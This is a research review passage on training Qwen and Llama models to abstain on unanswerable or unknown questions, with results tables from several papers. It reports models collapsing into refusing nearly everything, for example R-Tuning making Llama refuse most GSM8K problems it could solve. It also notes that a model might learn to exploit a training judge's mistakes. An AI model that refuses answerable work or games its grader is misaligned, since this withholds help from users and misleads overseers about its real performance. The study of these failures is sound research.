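The part in square brackets is the average gain from answering. The factor p(1 − p) appears because when a model almost never answers, training has few answers to score. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. With a penalty of 4.5 and a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the push towards answering is about 0.18 in the first case and 0.00007 in the second.

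Developers usually expect the KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which discourages drifting away from the starting model, to prevent such extremes. Here its pull on v has the strength

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(v-v_0)$$

where v₀ is the starting score and β is the weight that developers give to the penalty. It contains the same factor p(1 − p). If the model stops answering, the pull back towards its starting behaviour fades together with the reward for answering.

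Some mixes of questions can bring a model to this point. Suppose a model gets 25% of answers right on four-fifths of the training questions and 95% right on the rest, and a wrong answer costs 4.5. Answering everything earns about −2.4 per question, abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering only the easy questions would earn about +0.15. Most questions push the model to answer less, and if it can't yet tell the two kinds apart well, it also answers fewer of the easy ones. Eventually it answers so rarely that the possible gain of 0.15 has hardly any effect on training. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −2.4 towards 0, so a chart of the reward shows steady improvement.

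Che and colleagues prove that this collapse can happen under three main conditions. Answering everything must lose reward on average, that is, average accuracy must be below the threshold. The decisions on different questions must depend on a shared signal with a limited range, so that a change on one question affects others. And the model must sample abstentions during training. If each question had its own score, the model would approach the correct threshold. In the theory, the collapse isn't permanent, but recovery can take an extremely long time.

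The first condition is not unusual for hard factual questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that uses the ternary scoring rule. When the test launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

Some common remedies don't help. A bonus for varied output fades in the same way as the KL penalty. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones makes each update stronger, but each update then takes more responses, so the reward's expected effect per response stays the same. A KL penalty calculated in the opposite direction would keep the answer rate above zero, but it isn't the usual one.

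GRPO also changes the effective penalty when answers become rare. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −√7 (about −2.65) whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. A lone correct answer has an advantage of +2.65. These advantages balance when the model is right half the time, so the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5. With a designed penalty of 4.5, training then encourages rare answers on questions with an accuracy between 50% and 82%, although the reward was meant to discourage them. When the model answers these questions more often, training discourages answers again. Its answer rate can settle at a low level that depends on the group size and not on the penalty.

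### Experiments with Qwen2.5

Che and colleagues tested the theory with short factual questions on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, but not on Llama. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on about 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so GRPO's scaling can't have caused any collapse.

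On 500 held-out questions that the 1.5B model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. At step 8,000, it was no more than 0.00002. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the probability stayed at 1.000. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. After the collapse, the measured effects of the reward and the KL penalty on the decision to answer were both practically zero.

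The 7B model's median probability on the questions it knew started at about 0.56, but it also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900 and ended with a median of 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. This was a single run, and the recovery came so late that many training projects would have ended before it. In the control run, the probability rose to 0.93 within ten steps. The two runs began with the same model and abstention rate but went in opposite directions because the reward treated the hard questions differently.

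### Training a confidence report instead

To prevent the collapse, Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question, so it keeps receiving information about which answers are right. A small added component reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Developers apply the threshold only when they deploy the model, by withholding answers whose confidence is too low.

The reward for each answer is

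$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. On average, it is best for the model to report its true chance of being right.

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward because a model could increase its reward by making its answers worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 receives 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 receives 1. Adding a reward α for each correct answer removes this incentive if α is greater than 1. Che and colleagues set α to 2, which raises the first model's average reward to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1.

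With this reward, the 1.5B model's confidence exceeded the threshold on 78% to 81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished at 98% and 94%, respectively. The added component's ability to read the smaller model's confidence limited how much that model improved. The component reads the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

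### How this fits with successful ternary rewards

The ternary reward has worked in practice. *TIAR* and TruthRL, a training method built on this reward, both reduce wrong answers without making models refuse everything. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because the ternary penalty is already 1 and GRPO's scaling therefore doesn't move the threshold. Collapse also requires average accuracy below 50%, and carefully chosen questions or retrieved documents may keep accuracy above that.

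But low accuracy doesn't always lead to collapse. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and their figures imply that it initially got only about 20% right. Answering everything should lose reward at that accuracy, yet after training with the ternary reward, the model still answered about a fifth of the questions. The other conditions for collapse may not have held. The model reasoned in writing before deciding whether to answer, so it may have had better information about each question than a single shared signal provides. The penalty was also much smaller than 4.5.

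Che and colleagues acknowledge that they used language models from one family, chose the question mix to meet the first condition, and didn't test refusals in free text. Their proof also leaves out common features of training such as clipping. The experiments show that collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary abstention training or whether Llama is more or less prone to it.

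### How the model family could matter

The starting abstention rate matters most when it is close to zero. At starting rates between 15% and 50%, at least 73% of groups of eight responses to an unanswerable question contain an abstention, so a difference between two models within that range should mainly affect how fast they learn to abstain. Near 0.1%, a difference could affect whether they learn to abstain at all.

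A model's accuracy on the training questions affects what it learns from the reward. The table shows each model's approximate accuracy on three sets of factual questions before reinforcement learning, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures for questions the model answered and questions it declined to answer.

| Model | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81 | 51 | 35 |
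| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 37 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60 | 33 | 20 |

Llama can answer more of these questions correctly than Qwen, so the ternary reward should lead it to attempt more of them, even if both families learn equally well from the reward. On mathematics, where Qwen models are usually more accurate, Qwen could attempt more. This difference disappears on unanswerable problems, because every model's accuracy is zero.

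A model also needs some internal sign of whether its answer is right. Without one, training can only make it answer more or less often regardless of the question. In simulations by Che and colleagues, the model had a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and the penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5. The best possible policy answered 47% of the questions when the model's confidence separated the two halves well, but only 3.5% when it separated them poorly. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore have good reason to abstain at very different rates.

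Zhang and colleagues trained the three models for accuracy alone and then tested how well several confidence measures ranked right answers above wrong ones. Some measures were based on the model's output, such as the probability of its answer, its judgement of whether the answer was true, and the agreement between repeated samples. These mostly changed little in the two Qwen models but often became much less reliable in Llama, especially on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A probe retrained on each model's activations remained about as accurate as before, so Llama's activations still contained much of the information about which answers were right, even though its outputs reflected it less well.

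## Abstention training on unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues trained three Qwen models and one Llama model on the same unanswerable problems with the same reward for abstaining, which is the most direct way to compare the families. The Llama model learned to abstain about as well as the Qwen models of similar size, and the only model that barely learned was a Qwen model.

### Making the problems

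Shi and colleagues started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with answers. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite problems in one of the five ways described earlier. In one example from its instructions, Suzanne's parents pledge money for each kilometre of a 5-kilometre race, and the altered version omits the distance. In another, three people share some marbles, and the question is how many a fourth person has. They told o3-mini to try to solve each altered problem and change it again if it succeeded. It also had to avoid giveaway words such as "unknown" and "missing", and could decline if no plausible change was possible.

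Judging whether an olympiad problem still has an answer takes expertise, so two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples. They found that 87% of o3-mini's problems were unanswerable, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. They agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Perhaps one in eight of the altered training problems therefore had an answer, and the reward taught models to refuse them. The test set, SUM, is more reliable because people verified all 246 of its unanswerable problems.

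Every prompt ended with the "I don't know" instruction described earlier. A response received a reward of 1 if it correctly answered an answerable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Each run had 200 steps with 1,024 responses per step. In the main experiment, unanswerable versions replaced 10% of the training problems, so each model wrote about 20,000 responses to them.

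### Refusals before and after

Training only on solvable problems removed most of the models' initial refusals. On UMWP, the set of altered word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08. Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax. The next table compares models trained on no unanswerable problems with models trained on 10% unanswerable problems.

| Refusal rate | SUM | UMWP | SelfAware |
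|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 |

Llama's refusal rate on SUM rose from 0.00 to 0.75, so its difficulty with reinforcement learning on mathematics did not extend to abstention. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gets better at mathematics even with random rewards, hardly learned to abstain on mathematics.

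The two instruction-tuned models make the fairest comparison. The Qwen model finished 15 points above Llama on SUM, 6 points above on UMWP and 29 points above on SelfAware. The difference on SUM is too large to be due to the choice of test questions, but Shi and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. The two 7B Qwen models differ only in instruction tuning and are 17 points apart on SUM, so instruction tuning could easily account for the 15-point difference between Qwen and Llama.

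### Why did one Qwen model fail?

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did learn to abstain when the training set contained more unanswerable problems. Its average refusal rate over the three tests stayed at about 0.15 when up to 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, then reached 0.9 at 30% and 0.95 at 50%. Its abstentions may at first have been too rare to earn much reward. A model that abstains on one problem in a thousand would be rewarded for abstaining about 20 times at 10% and 100 times at 50%. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of these rewards the model earned, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

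The model could still produce the phrase. After ordinary training, it refused 16% of SelfAware's factual questions, more than any other model, but none of the unanswerable mathematics problems. With the 10% mix, its refusal rate on SelfAware more than doubled, but its rate on SUM, which resembles the training problems, reached only 1%. Its failure to abstain seems specific to mathematics, perhaps because most of the problems in its specialised training had solutions.

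Other differences could explain the failure. The model has less than a quarter as many parameters as the others, is a base model, and was limited to 3,000 tokens per response instead of 8,000. Being a base model doesn't explain the failure on its own, because Qwen2.5-7B is also one and learned well with the 10% mix. The experiment can't separate the effects of size, token limit and mathematical specialisation.

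The experiment also did not include a Llama base model. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline some questions it was unsure about, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may already have abstained sometimes, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that behavior. A Llama base model might have needed more unanswerable problems or more training to learn to abstain.

Instruction tuning made learning faster. With mixes of 10% or more, the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models often levelled off within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. With a 1% mix, none of the four models learned to abstain reliably.

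The paper's text and its results table disagree in places. The text gives Llama's average refusal rate without unanswerable problems as 0.2 to 0.25, while the table gives 0.00 or 0.01 on each test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the text gives about 0.15 and the table implies 0.05. The text describes learning curves, so it may refer to a different point in training. The table also misstates two of its own differences. For example, it lists Llama's loss on GSM8K as 1 point instead of 4. None of these errors changes the main result, because Llama's refusal rates with the 10% mix are far above either baseline.

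### Do the models recognise unanswerable problems?

A model could raise its refusal rate by refusing more of everything. Suppose it refuses the same share r of all questions, whether or not they have an answer. It then gets at most 1 − r of the answerable ones right, so

$$\text{refusal rate}+\text{accuracy}\le r+(1-r)=1$$

where the refusal rate is for unanswerable questions and the accuracy is for answerable ones. A sum above 1 on comparable questions means that the model refuses unanswerable ones more often. A sum below 1 is inconclusive, because a model can also lose accuracy through ordinary mistakes.

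With the 10% mix, Llama refused 79% of UMWP problems and correctly answered 79% of GSM8K problems, for a sum of 1.58. The sums for the two 7B Qwen models were 1.69 and 1.70. UMWP and GSM8K aren't matched sets, but both consist of elementary word problems, so all three models very probably learned to distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones. People wrote the UMWP problems, so the models weren't just recognising o3-mini's style of editing.

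The models lost a little accuracy in gaining this ability. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the 10% mix lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for Llama and by 2.2 to 3.6 points for the Qwen models. A 50% mix lowered it more, with Qwen2.5-7B averaging about 0.45 instead of 0.55 and Llama 0.25 instead of 0.36.

The apparent transfer to factual questions is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues tested only the unanswerable part of SelfAware, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 1.00. The high scores show that refusal spread beyond mathematics, but not that the models could distinguish unanswerable factual questions from answerable ones.

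### Explaining what is missing

Asking a model why a problem is unanswerable is one way to check whether it has found the flaw. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to follow each refusal with an explanation or a request for the missing information. The training began with fine-tuning on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used GRPO on Shi and colleagues' problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Refusing an unanswerable problem earned a reward of 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a small verifier model judged the explanation correct. Refusing an answerable problem carried a penalty of 1.

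The table shows percentages on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions on mathematics, medicine, fact-checking and other subjects. The last column counts unanswerable questions that a model both refused and explained correctly.

| Model | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, refused | Correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.4 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.2 | 12.7 | 2.3 |
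| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| 3B after fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 37.0 |
| 3B after reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| 3B after both (Abstain-R1) | 68.1 | 20.4 | 55.1 |

Before training, Llama refused fewer unanswerable questions than the 7B Qwen model but far more than the 3B one. Llama and the 7B model both abstained often enough for a reward to take effect quickly. The 3B model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its few refusals don't suggest that it recognised which questions were unanswerable.

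These starting rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Zhai and colleagues added five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, the 3B model's refusal rate rose from 9.4% to 59.2%. The 7B model's refusal rate hardly changed, but its rate of correct explanations rose from 2.3% to 36.7%. Llama's score of zero for explanations may therefore mean only that it didn't write them in the expected form. Zhai and colleagues didn't try the worked examples on Llama or train a Llama model.

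The version trained only with reinforcement learning refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions and 12.5% of answerable ones, so it could often tell them apart. But only about one in eight of its correct refusals came with a correct explanation, partly because explanations earned little reward. In a sample of 174 explanations of mathematics problems, the verifier accepted 61, while o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, accepted 153. A missing or poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model refused for no good reason.

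Abstain-R1 distinguished unanswerable from answerable problems much better in mathematics than in other subjects. In mathematics, it refused 68.6% of unanswerable problems and only 0.4% of answerable ones. In fact-checking, the figures were 73.0% and 50.0%, and in world knowledge they were 58.5% and 39.0%. Reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. It seems to have taught the model to make this distinction mostly in mathematics, while making it more likely to refuse in other subjects whether or not a problem was answerable. A similar effect could explain the high SelfAware scores in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

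The reward also affects how often a model refuses. Without the penalty for refusing answerable questions, the 3B model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. When Zhai and colleagues left unanswerable problems out of training, the model's refusal rate fell to 4.4%.

Other researchers adjust the data or reward more kinds of response. *Pause or Fabricate* (2026) uses equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, because training only on incomplete ones would lead a model to treat every problem as incomplete. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the most reward for asking about the missing premise, less for a conditional answer and least for abstaining. For the shortened blackboard problem, a conditional answer would be that the erased number is 7 if the list starts at 1.

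### Impossible puzzles for Qwen and Llama

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems. Most of the unsolvable ones were puzzles, including mazes and Game24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. A program tried every expression or route to establish which puzzles were impossible. The researchers also used a DeepSeek model to insert contradictions into problems from AIME, the mathematics competition.

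Training used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct solution or for correctly reporting that none exists. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable carried a penalty of 0.5. A model could also respond that a problem was beyond its capabilities, which was rewarded if too few of the group's responses were correct.

The table compares two Qwen3 models with a distilled Llama 3 8B. The runs that used only solvable problems omitted the 0.5 penalty and were shorter than the final runs.

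| Model | Training | Solvable, solved (%) | Unsolvable, recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 23.0 | 41.7 |
| | Solvable only | 22.2 | 68.8 |
| | Both (final) | 25.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| | Solvable only | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| | Both (final) | 69.4 | 87.5 |
| Distilled Llama | None | 15.9 | 34.6 |
| | Solvable only | 39.6 | 4.1 |
| | Both (final) | 51.3 | 58.9 |

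Training on solvable problems alone had opposite effects in the two families. Llama almost stopped reporting that puzzles were unsolvable, as Shi and colleagues' results would suggest, while both Qwen models did so more often. One possible reason is that the untrained Llama often gave up, describing the problem as beyond its capabilities in 34% of cases, compared with 3% after training. Its accuracy on solvable problems more than doubled during training, so attempting an answer became much more rewarding. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy didn't improve, and it gave up more often after training. Qwen3-4B fits this explanation less well, because both of its scores rose.

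A small change to the reward produced the same collapse in Qwen, so the difference isn't a fixed property of the families. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on solvable problems with the 0.5 penalty, its recognition of unsolvable ones fell from 41.7% to 4.2%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 38.8% to 44.4%.

With unsolvable problems in the training set, Llama learned to recognise many of them but remained behind both Qwen models. The results differed widely between puzzles. On Game24, the final Llama solved 80% of possible puzzles, close to Qwen3-1.7B's 84%, but recognised only 22% of impossible ones, down from 48% before training. Qwen3-1.7B recognised 100%. Llama can therefore catch up with a Qwen model at solving a number game without learning to recognise impossible puzzles, which had seemed possible from the Countdown experiments.

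Llama, however, did better on another puzzle, which asks for a path that visits every point of a network once. It solved 74% of the solvable puzzles and recognised 92% of the impossible ones, while Qwen3-1.7B managed 27% and 85%. Most of these tests have only about 50 puzzles of each kind, and the models differ in size, generation and the source of their reasoning training, so the results don't support a general ranking of the two families.

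Some of the high recognition rates are also weak evidence that a model can detect unsolvable problems. After training, Qwen3-1.7B recognised 95% of unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones. It may be calling nearly every maze unsolvable, and before training it already gave that answer for 86% of the unsolvable mazes. On Game24, the same model's recognition rate on unsolvable puzzles and its solve rate on solvable ones add up to 184%, so it clearly distinguishes the two kinds.

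### Conclusions that do not follow

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions whose premises don't determine the answer, like the one about Ana and the violinists. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who trained probes to look for recognition inside reasoning models.

The first dataset, GraphLA, contains problems that relate the prices of dishes, for example by stating that two crab cakes cost 12 dollars more than two burritos. Given one price, a model can work out the others step by step. Removing a statement needed to work out the requested price makes the problem unanswerable, and the correct answer becomes "Unknown". Irrelevant statements remain, so it isn't obvious that one is missing. Half of the 5,346 training questions were unanswerable.

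Ordinary GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" to every question. Each table cell gives the percentage of unanswerable questions labelled correctly, followed by the percentage of answerable questions answered with the right price.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 / 0.7 | 16.8 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| GRPO | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
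| Easy questions, then GRPO | 89.2 / 99.0 | 100 / 0 | 99.3 / 94.9 |
| ANCHOR | 91.9 / 39.4 | 98.3 / 22.9 | 99.3 / 99.3 |

The untrained models almost never calculated a price correctly, so they earned hardly any reward on the answerable questions. Answering "Unknown" earned a reward on half of the questions and became the models' only response. This happened even with Qwen3-1.7B, which at the start had correctly answered "Unknown" to only 0.7% of unanswerable questions. Overall accuracy still rose to 50%.

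The remedies worked by making the answerable questions learnable too. In the easy-first method, models began with five dishes instead of 15, which let the two larger models learn both to calculate prices and to recognise when they couldn't. ANCHOR adds a correct worked solution to every group of responses, so that GRPO always has a success to reinforce. These solutions follow every available chain before reaching a conclusion, unlike the backtracking examples for Countdown, which lacked an exhaustive search.

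When Liu and colleagues used eight dishes instead of five for the easy questions in the first stage, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct failed completely, while Qwen3-1.7B learned even faster. A model seems to need enough success on answerable questions before it can learn anything beyond the label.

GraphLI, their second dataset, tests formal logic. It gives rules such as "if Xander had lunch at the cafeteria, then Tina voted in the student elections" and asks whether a conclusion follows from them. Models answer yes or no, and "no" means only that the premises don't establish the conclusion. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B correctly identified 84.1% of conclusions that didn't follow and 72.9% of those that did, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still did no better than guessing. When the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked solutions, GRPO led it to answer "yes" every time, which shows that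 a collapse can favour either label. Starting training with shorter arguments brought all three models to between 87% and 91% overall accuracy.

Liu and colleagues used only Qwen models. Nothing in the explanation for the collapse is specific to Qwen, so a Llama model that couldn't calculate the prices would probably fail in the same way. Whether a model collapses should depend on how difficult the questions are for it.

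### Learning to act on a missing premise

On simpler problems, a model may already recognise that information is missing and only need to learn to abstain. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested this by training Qwen3 models on a single unanswerable problem about a payphone call, which omits the initial price per minute. The model learns, without a reward, to imitate its own responses to a prompt that tells it to abstain if the question is unanswerable. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions without that prompt, up from 47.0%, and wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable ones.

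Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the flaw in nearly four-fifths of the unanswerable questions in its written reasoning, but then gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. Training cut this share to 4.5%. A probe fitted to the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions as well after training as before. This result and the written reasoning suggest that Qwen3-4B mostly learned to act on flaws it could already detect.

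The training depended on the missing premise. When Li and Gu restored the sentence with the initial price and repeated the training, Qwen3-4B abstained correctly on only 45.8% of unanswerable questions, slightly less than before. Their method also needs a model that already abstains to some extent when prompted. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does so on many questions, but Li and Gu did not test any Llama models.

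## Abstention training on factual questions

Whether a model should abstain on a factual question depends on what it knows, so Qwen and Llama can learn equally well from the same reward and still abstain at different rates. In one direct comparison, a Qwen model trained with the ternary reward abstained on about two-thirds of factual questions, and a Llama model trained the same way abstained on about half. The gap probably has more to do with which facts each model knows than with how well it learned to abstain.

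### One reward, two families

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO with the ternary reward. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web pages that may help answer them. The paper tested the models on CRAG and on three benchmarks not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require a model to combine several facts. Every prompt allowed "I don't know" as a response, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged the answers.

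The table shows averages across the four tests when the models had no documents to consult. The paper reports wrong and correct answers, and the last column shows the remainder, calculated from those figures.

| Model | Reward | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | 61.4 | 22.7 | 15.9 |
| | Binary | 70.6 | 28.6 | 0.8 |
| | Ternary | 12.9 | 18.6 | 68.5 |
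| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before training | 53.1 | 32.1 | 14.8 |
| | Binary | 63.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary | 20.5 | 31.0 | 48.5 |

The two models started with almost the same abstention rate and ended 20 percentage points apart. But the choice of reward affected abstention far more than the model family did. The binary reward, which here gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, nearly eliminated abstention in both models.

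Abstention training reduced Qwen's rate of correct answers by 4.1 points, nearly a fifth of its earlier level, and Llama's by only 1.1 points.

### Why Qwen abstained more

Under the ternary reward, a model scores higher on average by abstaining on questions it would get wrong more than half the time. Before training, Qwen was right on 27% of the questions it attempted and Llama on 38%, so Qwen had more to gain from abstaining.

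According to *KARL* (2026), another paper on training models to abstain, most of the GRPO response groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, rewarding abstention even slightly more than a wrong answer makes abstention more common. A model that knows fewer answers should produce more such groups.

Wei and colleagues tracked these groups in Llama, but nobody has counted them in Qwen and Llama side by side. In Llama, abstention became more common in groups without a correct answer and less common in groups with one. Wei and colleagues also picked out difficult CRAG questions that models failed to answer under almost every training method. With documents available, the trained Llama abstained on 84.5% of these and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. Its overall abstention rate on CRAG was 24%, so it was abstaining selectively.

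Retrieved documents narrowed the gap between the families. Averaged over the four tests, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6% after training, and Llama's fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. The calculated abstention rates rose from 15% to 48% for Qwen and from 8% to 37% for Llama. Llama's correct answers also rose, from 37.7% to 44.4%, while Qwen's fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.6%. Llama therefore seems to have learned to use the documents better as well as to abstain.

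Llama can also stop answering almost completely. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based check, Llama answered 3.6% of CRAG questions wrongly and practically none correctly, so it must have abstained on about 96%. A plausible reason is that a simple rule rejects correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering earns less reward than it should. Che and colleagues analyse a similar collapse into abstention in training that penalises wrong answers.

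### Adjusting the reward to the question

The ternary reward gives every abstention a 0, however hard the question is. *TIAR* keeps this reward but changes the advantage of each abstention after GRPO has calculated it:

$$
A_{\text{abstain}} \leftarrow A_{\text{abstain}}+\lambda(1-2\hat p),\qquad \hat p=\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w}
$$

Here n_c and n_w are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the group, so p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. The constant λ sets the strength of the adjustment and is 1 in the main experiments.

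In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6 and the adjustment adds 0.67 to the advantage of abstaining, raising it from +0.71 to about +1.37. If four answers are correct and two wrong, p̂ is 2/3 and the advantage of abstaining falls from −0.30 to about −0.63. Because the advantages of correct and wrong answers stay the same, the adjustment doesn't weaken the encouragement for rare correct answers, as a higher reward for abstaining would. When the researchers built the adjustment into the reward itself, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the plain ternary reward.

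The paper compares training methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 656 CRAG questions for training and AbstentionBench for testing. Its main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the refusal rate and the share of abstentions that were justified, so a model needs both to be high to score well. The table gives F1 on one test for each kind of question. R-Tuning is a supervised method described in the next part of this section.

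| Test | Llama, R-Tuning | Llama, ternary | Llama, TIAR | Qwen3, R-Tuning | Qwen3, ternary | Qwen3, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns (answer unknown) | 91.7 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| BBQ (underspecified intent) | 82.4 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| FreshQA (outdated information) | 69.9 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| UMWP (underspecified context) | 75.3 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
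| QAQA (false premise) | 56.0 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| KUQ (subjective) | 75.0 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

On Llama, TIAR averages 78.2 across these six tests and the plain ternary reward averages 77.8. On Qwen3, TIAR averages 85.3 and the ternary reward 86.0. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The gap between the two models is much larger, at about eight points with the ternary reward. But the table has no scores from before training, so Qwen3 may have started ahead. Qwen3-8B is also newer than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model generation from that of model family.

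Another problem is that the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both assigned the training rewards and scored the tests, so a model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without losing points on the tests. The judge put Qwen3-8B's accuracy on FreshQA, which asks about recent facts, at 88% to 90% after these three kinds of training. The much larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored 70.5% and 81.8% on what seems to be a different sample of FreshQA questions. An 8B model is unlikely to know recent facts better than they do, so the judge probably scored Qwen3's responses too high.

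### Supervised training on the limits of knowledge

R-Tuning uses ordinary fine-tuning to train a model on examples of abstention. In the version that Wei and colleagues used, the model answers each training question 256 times, and if every answer is wrong, the target response becomes "I don't know". The targets depend on what the model knew before fine-tuning and don't change as it learns.

In the *TIAR* comparison, R-Tuning was best or tied for best among the three methods in the table on three of six tests with Qwen3, but worst on five of six with Llama. Llama's accuracy on FreshQA was 40% after R-Tuning, compared with 54% after training with the ternary reward. *TIAR* attributes the difference between the models to how well each one followed instructions before training, but does not test this.

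*TruthRL* reports that, without documents, R-Tuning cut the share of questions Qwen2.5 answered wrong from 61.4% to 11.3%, while Llama still answered 33.5% wrong. But Qwen2.5 did this by refusing about 79% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. R-Tuning therefore changed Qwen more than Llama in this comparison too, though much of the change was refusing questions it could have answered.

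R-Tuning also made Llama refuse many mathematics problems it could previously solve. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama refused 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%. When trained with the ternary reward instead, it refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues report this test only for Llama, so it doesn't show whether Qwen would react the same way.

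### Why raw scores mislead

Wei and colleagues summarise their results with a "truthfulness" score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Without documents, training raised Qwen's score from −38.7 to 5.7 and Llama's from −20.9 to 10.5. Qwen gained more, but it could have gained 38.7 of its 44.4 points by refusing every question, which gives a score of 0.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but also far fewer correct ones (4.95% against 72%). We can't tell from these figures which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

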